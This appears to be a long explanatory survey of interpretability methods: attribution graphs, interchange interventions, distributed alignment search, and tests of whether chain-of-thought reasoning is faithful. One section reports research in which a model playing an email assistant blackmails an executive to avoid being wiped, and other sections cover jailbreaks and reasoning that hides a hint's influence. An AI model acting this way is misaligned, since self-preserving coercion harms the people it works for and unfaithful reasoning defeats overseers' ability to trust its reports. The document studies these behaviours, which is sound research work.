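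The choice of features also changes the paths in an attribution graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced one another across layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph has the wrong causal structure.

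### Checking the graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model need testing. Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing a feature in the original model and measuring the effect on later features and on the output. In their main method, constrained patching, they calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and let the later layers respond.

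The reported intervention results generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some exceptions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, the graph had one route for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

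Three measurements describe the agreement more generally:

- On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the changes in later features. The rank correlation between the influence of one feature on another and the size of this change was 0.72.
- Influence predicted the effect of an ablation on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did.
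- When they made matching changes in the original and local replacement models, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

The correlation of 0.72 supports using influence to find important features. The comparison used absolute values, so the correlation does not show whether a graph has the right signs. It also reflects the ranking of effects more than their size.

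These checks keep the attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so they cannot detect an effect that passes through a change in attention. Ameisen and colleagues note that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge, because both use the same fixed weights. Only the later steps of a chain can seriously test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features together, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often pushed features to negative values because setting them to zero had done too little. Agreement under these conditions shows that a route exists, but it is weak evidence of how much the route contributes in the original run.

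Hanna and colleagues' software makes such tests easier to repeat. It works with openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters. It offers constrained patching, a version that measures only direct effects, and iterative patching. Iterative patching recalculates the features within the chosen range, so it includes their responses to one another, but errors can build up.

### Adding attention

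Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap left by fixed attention patterns. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier position by computing a score from the residual stream at both positions. If the stream at the current position is a sum of features with activations aᵢ, and the stream at the earlier position is a sum of features with activations bⱼ, the score is:

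score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ

plus terms for constants and errors. The head's weights determine mᵢⱼ. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that drew the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, which they call head loadings.

To make this manageable, they replaced the transcoders with features taken from the residual stream at every layer. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Features at every layer divide these chains into single steps. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an edge may describe only small changes around one particular prompt.

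On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found heads that attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally" made the model predict generic aunts' names. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to an option that had "correct answer" features. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features on option B and added them to another option, which changed the model's answer.

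In the "Sally" experiment, the researchers had to alter 3–10% of all the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they could get the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending, as in the Hydra effect. The new graphs also do not automatically explain how positions compete for attention. A head's attention to one word depends on its scores for all the others, so a feature can increase attention to "Sally" by lowering the score of a different name.

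Researchers have since applied circuit tracing to probes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same kind of edge and keeps the features that explain 80% of the effect and the edges that explain 95% of what remains. Tracing backwards from a probe can show how a network computes the value the probe reads. Whether later components use that value depends on the edges from the features the probe reads towards the output.

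## Testing whether a network computes a given variable

If patching a group of activations changes the output, the group affects the output. Researchers often want to make the more specific claim that the group carries a particular variable, such as the sum of two numbers or whether a request is dangerous. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and patching some of its neurons with their activations from another input changes the answer. The neurons might carry a, the partial sum a + b or the whole total. Each possibility would change the answer by a different amount, so a researcher can tell them apart by predicting the exact new answer for each and checking which prediction matches the network's output.

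### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The theory behind such predictions is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks with the weather, whose huge number of small variables people understand through a few large ones. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. In the basic case, a researcher assigns each variable in the simple model to a separate group of activations and specifies a rule for translating those activations into the variable's value. Changing the activations and translating the result must then give the same values as making the translated change in the simple model.

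*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs. When the inputs are false and true, the first hidden neuron is −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as false. Setting the neuron to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as true. Setting the corresponding variable to true in the simple model also makes that model's output true.

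Researchers choose values for such tests by using interchange interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines these as running a model on one input, the base, with some variables set to the values they would have on another input, the source. In a network, this is activation patching, but the researcher also makes the swap in the simple model to predict what the network should do.

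*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b, keeps c separately, and then adds the two. With inputs from Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the simple model on the base (1, 3, 5). S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the source (4, 5, 6). S is 9 and the output is 15.
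3. Run it on the base again with S set to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14, which is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly carry S. Then run it on the base with the saved activations in place, and check whether the output is 14.

Other hypotheses about the same activations give other predictions:

| What the activations carry | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (2, 2, 2), source (7, 1, 4) |
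|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 11 |
| b | 11 | 5 |
| a + b | 14 | 10 |
| b + c | 12 | 7 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 12 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 | 6 |

Only the second swap can distinguish a from b + c. Researchers therefore test many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. If the numbers run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so researchers would usually test only a sample of the pairs.

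A wrong hypothesis can still score above zero. If the activations carry only a, the prediction for a + b will be right whenever b is the same in both inputs, which is 10% of the time. If patching the activations has no effect, the prediction will be right whenever a + b is the same in both inputs, which is 6.7% of the time. When the output is only yes or no, a useless hypothesis may score about 50%.

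Tests on real networks often give intermediate scores. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested GPT-2 small on adding three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 5 to 11, the hypotheses a + b, b + c and a + c all had intermediate accuracy, which suggests the model doesn't move from one stage of the sum to the next in a single step. An intermediate score by itself doesn't show whether a hypothesis is right for some inputs or roughly right for all of them.

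### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other variables, so swapping whole neurons can fail even when the hypothesis is right. Distributed alignment search looks for one or more directions that carry the variable. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates between the base and the source, and rotates the result back. The rotation is arbitrary at first, and gradient descent adjusts it to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the simple model's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on swaps that the search did not use.

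For example, suppose two neurons in the adding network each mix the partial sum with c:

h₁ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c

y = 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂

The output y is always a + b + c, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) carries a + b:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 3, 5) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 10.2 | 3.6 | 15 |
| Base with h₁ swapped | 10.2 | 0.2 | 14.32 |
| Base with h₂ swapped | 6.4 | 3.6 | 9.68 |
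| Base with the direction (0.6, 0.8) swapped | 9.4 | 4.2 | 14 |

Only the last swap gives the predicted 14. The search is useful because it can find such directions without anyone knowing the equations. But it also optimizes for the result the researcher is looking for, which leads to the first two objections below.

### Patching through unused pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They show this with a network that copies its input x to its output:

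h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, because it carries x but does not affect the output. The second neuron, h₂, is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ passes x on to the output.

We now patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂. The patch spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each, so the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if we had changed x to 5. But h₃ keeps its original value, and the output changed only because of h₂, which is never active on a normal run.

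Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the recipient task from the earlier sections. They patched between prompts that differed only in which name came first ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"), to make the model give the wrong name. Using distributed alignment search, they found one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much of the margin between the two names each patch removed, with anything above 100% meaning that the model preferred the wrong name on average:

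| Patch | Share of the margin removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the margin, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. As in the toy network, removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. Such parts are easy to find in an MLP. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space do not affect its output.

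Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a check that removes the disconnected part would also reject good directions. When they apply it to h₃ itself in the toy network, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of h₃'s effect remains.

This figure depends on the length of the vector used for the patch. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector of length 0.45, which Wu and colleagues use without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. Rescaling to that length restores the full effect and raises the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss larger. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether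 the check works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the MLP patch made GPT-2 give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, although the model normally solves 91.6% of the prompts. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and compare it with accuracies of around 85% in their own work on the Alpaca model. Makelov and colleagues defend using the margin by noting that several components often contribute to the same answer, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

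The margin is the better measure for that reason, but it doesn't make the MLP direction a good explanation. The comparison with the whole MLP is the strongest evidence against it. The normal differences in that layer between the two prompts have almost no effect in the expected direction, so the patch is probably creating an influence that is absent from ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues mention another possibility, that the layer contains two real effects that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely because similar directions probably exist in every MLP between two components that communicate.

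Wu and colleagues would still consider such a direction an interesting discovery about the network, and it could be useful for steering. But it would be weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction to track the order of the names.

### Alignment maps that do the computation themselves

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between activations and variables to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that:

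- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every output can result from some activation in every layer;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

The result holds because each input has its own activations, so a complicated enough map can label them with the values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. A swap creates a new combination of labels, which the map can translate into any activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

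Sutter and colleagues tested this on a small network that decides whether two pairs of items are alike in being equal or unequal. With x₁ to x₄ for the items, the correct answer is:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The hypothesis was that the network first computes the two equalities inside the brackets. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the equalities were no longer available there in a simple form. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

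The same problem appears in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to name the recipient, and the hypothesis was that the middle layer carries a variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps gave near-perfect accuracy for untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

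Two other results limit the objection. The map had low accuracy on test prompts with names that were not in the data used to fit it, so it had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became accurate only as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was accurate throughout training.

The second result is a good reason to prefer linear maps here, but it doesn't show that networks store every variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some variables are stored in other ways, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even they may have performed some of the computation. A high score is much more convincing if the map also works on new names and the same type of map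 fails on an untrained network. Studies could report both checks.

### Several explanations for one network

Identifiability is whether the available evidence fixes a single answer to a causal question. Interchange interventions can fail to do this even in a very simple linear network. Suppose a layer just stores the three numbers separately, and the output adds them:

h₁ = a, h₂ = b, h₃ = c

y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

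To test for a + b, we swap in the source's value along the direction that carries it and leave a − b and c unchanged. With the same base and source as before, the activations change from (1, 3, 5) to (3.5, 5.5, 5), and the output is 14, as predicted. When we instead swap the value along the direction that carries b + c, the activations become (1, 4.5, 6.5) and the output is 12, also as predicted.

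Both hypotheses would score 100% over any number of swaps, and so would a + c, even though the network never computes a partial sum as a separate step. The test shows that the layer carries a + b in a form that affects the output correctly, but not that an earlier layer added a to b.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is by searching small networks exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network might, for instance, check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it might check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and then combine the results. They searched for explanations in two ways:

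- They looked for circuits that still computed XOR when everything else was removed, and then for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.
- They chose two algorithms in advance and looked for groups of neurons that carried their intermediate variables. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

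The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. In networks trained on a single logic gate, as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. None of these networks had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second.

These counts could include both a circuit and a slightly larger version of it, because a circuit passed if it was sufficient on its own, whether or not the rest of the network also mattered. XOR also has only four input combinations, so many different rules fit the same data. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no significant change after that. Language models have to do far more than four things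 with the same weights, which might narrow the possibilities further.

Using a larger network probably won't solve the problem by itself, though. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, but if those contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one in their experiments. They suggest stricter tests that account for all of a network's states and justify leaving components out.

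They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it might be good enough. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of tests is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass those tests and fail elsewhere. This matters most for safety, where developers need to know whether a method will still work on prompts they have not tried.

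### Stating what a claim identifies

To make this uncertainty visible, Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things with each claim. The first is the estimand, the exact quantity they want to know. Next is the class of interventions that would measure it. The last is the equivalence class, the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. For the linear adding network above, the statement might be:

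- Quantity: how the output changes when a + b takes its value from another input.
- Interventions: swaps along one direction in this layer, between inputs with numbers from 1 to 10.
- Explanations left: the network adds a and b first, adds b and c first, adds a and c first, or adds all three at once.

The data can limit which variables researchers can distinguish. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts will separate a sentiment variable from a topic variable. Some purposes don't require separating them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating it from the others.

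Their refusal example shows which claims an experiment supports at each of Pearl's three levels. The last row concerns a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse:

| Level | Experiment | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Check whether a layer's activations predict which prompts the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
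| Intervention | Set the activations to a chosen value and compare the refusal rate with the normal rate | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This layer is the refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Take one successful jailbreak and find a change in activations that leads to refusal | This change would have caused refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

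Each experiment leaves different explanations open. The first result could still be due to a common cause in an earlier layer. In the second, changing the layer itself changed the refusal rate, so a common cause can't fully explain the layer's role, but changing other layers might have had the same effect. Even the third leaves several explanations open, because many different changes might have made the model refuse that prompt.

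Joshi and colleagues also argue that patching can show a component is sufficient to change a behaviour, but not that it is necessary. Whether this is right depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose a model refuses 100 dangerous prompts but answers a harmless version of each. Suppose also that denoising a component, by copying its activation from each dangerous prompt into the run on the harmless version, causes refusal every time. This supports their claim, because the model might still refuse every dangerous prompt without that component.

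Now suppose noising the component in the dangerous prompts stops refusal on 40 of the 100. On those 40, the component's original activation was necessary for refusal, at least compared with the activation that replaced it. Joshi and colleagues call a component necessary for a single prompt if ablating it changes the output, and a researcher can test this directly by running the prompt again with the component ablated. Their claim is therefore too strong if "patching" includes noising, and they recommend doing both.

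A claim that a component is necessary must specify what stays fixed. Suppose a component is found necessary on 40 of 100 prompts. On some of the other 60, a backup may have taken over, and freezing the backup at its original value could make the component necessary there too. Necessity also doesn't imply uniqueness. An earlier component that supplies this one with its information could be just as necessary on the same 40 prompts.

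## Whether written reasoning and self-reports reflect real causes

Researchers have to search activations for the variables a network computes, but many language models also write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. It is natural to read this text, the chain of thought, as an account of why the model gave its answer. A reader might want to know three separate things about it:

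- Does the text affect the answer?
- Does the text mention what affected the answer?
- Would the model have given the same answer without writing the text?

Suppose a model writes "17 + 8 = 25" and answers 25. If an experimenter deletes the text, the model still answers 25, because it can do this sum without writing anything down. If the experimenter changes the text to "17 + 8 = 26", the model copies the mistake and answers 26. So the text affects the answer, even though the model would have reached the same answer without it. Changing a cause can reveal an influence that removing it does not, as in the case of the sergeant and the major.

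### Through the text or around it

Now suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". The hint could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. It could also change the answer directly, while the model writes reasoning that merely fits. Let H = 1 if the prompt contains the hint and T = 1 if the reasoning favours B. In each of the three models below, T = H on an ordinary run. The table shows the probability that the model answers B:

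| How the hint acts | Probability of B | Hint, own text | No hint, own text | No hint, text from the hinted run | Hint, text from the unhinted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the text | 0.2 + 0.6T | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Around the text | 0.2 + 0.6H | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.2 + 0.4T + 0.2H | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The three models behave identically on ordinary runs and differ only in the last two columns, which pair the text from one prompt with the other prompt. Comparing the first of these columns with the unhinted run gives the hint's natural indirect effect through the text, and comparing the second with the unhinted run gives its natural direct effect. Neither effect depends on whether the text mentions the hint. For example, a model in the first row could write several plausible arguments for B and never refer to the professor.

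*CASE* (2026) measures both routes. One of its metrics changes the chain of thought and keeps the question fixed, while another changes the question and keeps the chain of thought fixed. A model counts as more faithful if the first change often alters the answer and the second rarely does. The paper also replaces the whole chain with filler ("…") and counts how many answers change. In the 17 + 8 example, the filler test would find no effect, but editing the chain would change the answer.

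Agreement between the reasoning and the answer is weaker evidence. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has models produce an intermediate structure from which a fixed rule determines the right decision. The structure might be a checklist, with a rule to approve an application only if every box is ticked. A model's decision can match its checklist even if the model decided directly from the application without using the checklist. The stricter score therefore also requires the decision to follow the rule after someone edits the checklist.

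*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes the same distinction with activations. It measures how many concepts are active both when a model reasons and when it answers directly, then removes those shared concepts from the direct answer and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A small fall is little evidence that the concepts causally support the answer, although it could also occur because a backup mechanism compensates for their removal.

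### Resampling a chain of thought

A model that samples its words could have written many different chains of thought for the same prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use this in *Thought Branches* to test individual sentences. They keep the text up to a given sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the outcomes.

Macar and colleagues mainly study a scenario from earlier research on AI agents that turn against their employers. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted each outcome into one of six categories,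 from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Their basic measure of a sentence S is:

importance(S) = KL(outcomes when a sentence with a different meaning replaces S ‖ outcomes when S is present)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. A replacement counts as different from S if their similarity, calculated from numerical representations of their meaning, is below the median.

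This measure can miss important sentences because the model may write the same thing again later. Suppose a chain includes a plan to threaten Kyle and always ends in blackmail. After someone removes the plan, the model writes it again in 90 of 100 continuations and blackmails him in all 90. In the other ten, the plan never reappears and the model doesn't blackmail him. Removing the sentence lowers the overall blackmail rate only from 100% to 90%, which makes it seem unimportant even though the model blackmailed Kyle only when the plan was present.

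Macar and colleagues call a sentence's tendency to return its resilience, and measure it as follows:

1. Resample from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the match is close enough, resample from the position of the match and search again.
4. Stop when there is no close match. The score is the number of rounds the content survived.

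They then calculate a second measure, importance++, using only continuations in which the content never reappears.

Self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the least resilient type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001–0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and about equally likely, that would be a change of roughly two to four percentage points in the probability of blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had higher importance++, whereas the basic measure had shown little difference between sentence types.

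The result for plans is less informative than it looks. Importance++ selects continuations based on what the model wrote next, and a continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of why the plan is missing. Selection is a smaller problem for the self-preservation result, because even the selected continuations had nearly the same outcomes. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

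These experiments show that the sentences about survival did little to cause blackmail, but they leave open whether a motive to survive did more. The emails about the wipe remain in the prompt, so the model could compute such a motive from them without writing it down. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and make a similar reservation. To test whether the model intends to survive, in the sense defined earlier, an experimenter could guarantee its survival and see whether it still blackmails Kyle.

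### Edits that the model would not have written

Earlier studies often edited a chain of thought by hand. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model itself produced at the same point. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled the model's next sentence many times and chose samples with the intended meaning.

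The hand-written and borrowed sentences changed the final outcome very little on average, while some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. The immediate effects on the text differed less:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
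| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. Resampled sentences fit the surrounding text better, but they may also be more specific than a stock phrase like "Actually, I'm not sure about this", so the comparison may not isolate the effect of who wrote them. The comparison is still a good reason not to conclude that a chain of thought has no influence just because a crude edit didn't change the answer.

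*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests whether an agent's answer depends on its written reasoning. Khanzadeh reverses the logic of the first reasoning step, lets a GPT-4o agent continue, and counts a violation if the final answer stays almost the same. Violation rates were 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one example, the agent began from a premise denying that humans cause global warming and still gave its original answer. Khanzadeh reports that agents often notice and correct the contradiction, and counts this as unfaithful. But the agent writes the correction in the later steps, so its answer may still depend on the text. The evidence is also thin, since the paper gives its sample as 500 queries in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another.

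One way to prevent corrections is to cut off the chain after the altered step. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this and measure the margin between the logits of the correct answer and its strongest competitor. Their score is the percentage of the margin that the change removes:

score = 100 × (original margin − margin after corruption) ÷ |original margin|

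If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75, and if it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50. On a set of logic problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 20.6. Gemma-2-9B averaged −52.5, although it answered 99% of the problems correctly.

Gemma's score of −52.5 means that the corrupted, shortened text left it much more confident in the right answer than the full text did. Ye and colleagues conclude from this that Gemma's answers do not depend on its reasoning. The score does show that Gemma didn't need its reasoning, but changing the reasoning still had a large effect on its confidence. The researchers also found that a step's influence peaked about 70–85% of the way through the chain and then faded, but their method doesn't cleanly separate the influence of each step, because corrupting an earlier step also deletes more of the steps after it.

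### Moving hinted reasoning to an unhinted prompt

Macar and colleagues used the professor hint to study influences that a chain of thought never mentions. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

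Next, they moved the first sentence of the chain to a prompt without the hint, had the model finish the response 100 times, and recorded the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on to the end. This is the "text from the hinted run" experiment in the table of hints, with the text added one sentence at a time.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as Macar and colleagues moved more of the text. The frequency usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. They conclude that the hint "nudges" many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains of thought.

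Some of this rise would have occurred without a hint, because the researchers selected chains that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a model with no hint answers B 20% of the time. If we take only the chains that end in B and have the model continue from longer and longer opening sections, the share of B answers will rise from 20% towards 100% as the text gets closer to stating B. To isolate the hint's contribution, researchers would need to compare the hinted chains with unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer. But the experiment shows that the text alone can bias the answer, and that the bias does not depend on one obviously bad step.

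Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a particular gender and ethnicity. Models' reasoning about such candidates almost never mentions gender or ethnicity. By resampling, they found groups of sentences that made rejection more likely, such as remarks that a candidate was overqualified. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for the group that the model's decisions were already known to favour (correlation 0.25).

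In a separate regression, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of gender and ethnicity on the decision. This is weaker evidence than the resampling, because the regression only compares chains that the model happened to write. If the name influenced the decision internally, and the decision then shaped the sentences, the regression could give the same result. Such associations can be misleading. For example, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has hardly any effect on the decision, because the earlier text has already determined it.

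### Causal influence in RFEval

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, use a stricter definition of faithfulness. They place flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own chain of thought, let the model continue, and compare the result with its normal output. The flawed reasoning must support a different answer from the one the model originally favoured. The model is faithful on a question if it meets two conditions:

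- Stance consistency: in both outputs, the reasoning, explanation and answer support the same conclusion, or the text identifies the specific flaw that justifies a change.
- Causal influence: the flawed reasoning changes the conclusion of the model's later reasoning or its final answer.

Han and colleagues tested 12 openly available models on 7,186 questions and found that 49.7% of the outputs they evaluated were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Across subjects, it was lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%). After they accounted for differences between models and tasks, accuracy was not significantly related to faithfulness.

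Training also affected faithfulness. In two model families, versions trained on worked examples were faithful about 60% of the time. Further reinforcement learning reduced this to 46.3% in one family and 50.9% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards are based on correct answers and a tidy format, regardless of whether the reasoning leads to the answer.

"Unfaithful" covers several kinds of failure here. Most failures were inconsistencies after the flawed reasoning was added, such as when a model accepts the flaw and then gives the right answer without acknowledging the discrepancy. Fewer occurred because the reasoning had no causal influence on the answer. The 49.7% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that the reasoning did not affect.

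### Necessary steps, and a disagreement

Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency provide another definition. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call a chain sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To test whether a step is necessary, they replace it with an alternative, generate the rest of the chain again, and ask another model to judge whether the result is valid. With k new chains, and V equal to 1 for a valid chain and 0 for an invalid one, the step's score is:

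score = 1 − (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_k) ÷ k

The method deletes steps with low scores. On GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems, one version of the method shortened the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. The algorithm uses the correct answer to decide whether a chain is sufficient, so these results are for chains edited with the answer known. They show that many steps were unnecessary for a correct solution, but the model may still have used those steps when it first wrote the chain.

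The tests from RFEval and Yu and colleagues can disagree about the same reasoning. Suppose a model calculates 6 × 17 by writing "6 × 10 = 60", "6 × 7 = 42" and "60 + 42 = 102". When an experimenter plants "6 × 7 = 48", the model notices the mistake, explains it and still answers 102. Suppose also that if the new text may not repeat the correct value of 6 × 7, the model produces a valid solution in only two of ten attempts. The tests in this section would give:

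| Test | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RFEval | The model corrects the planted error and keeps its answer | No causal influence, so unfaithful |
| Necessity of the step | Two of ten new chains are valid | Score of 0.8, so probably necessary |
| Corrupt the step and cut off the rest | The model has no chance to correct the error, so the margin for 102 would probably fall | Probably a positive score |

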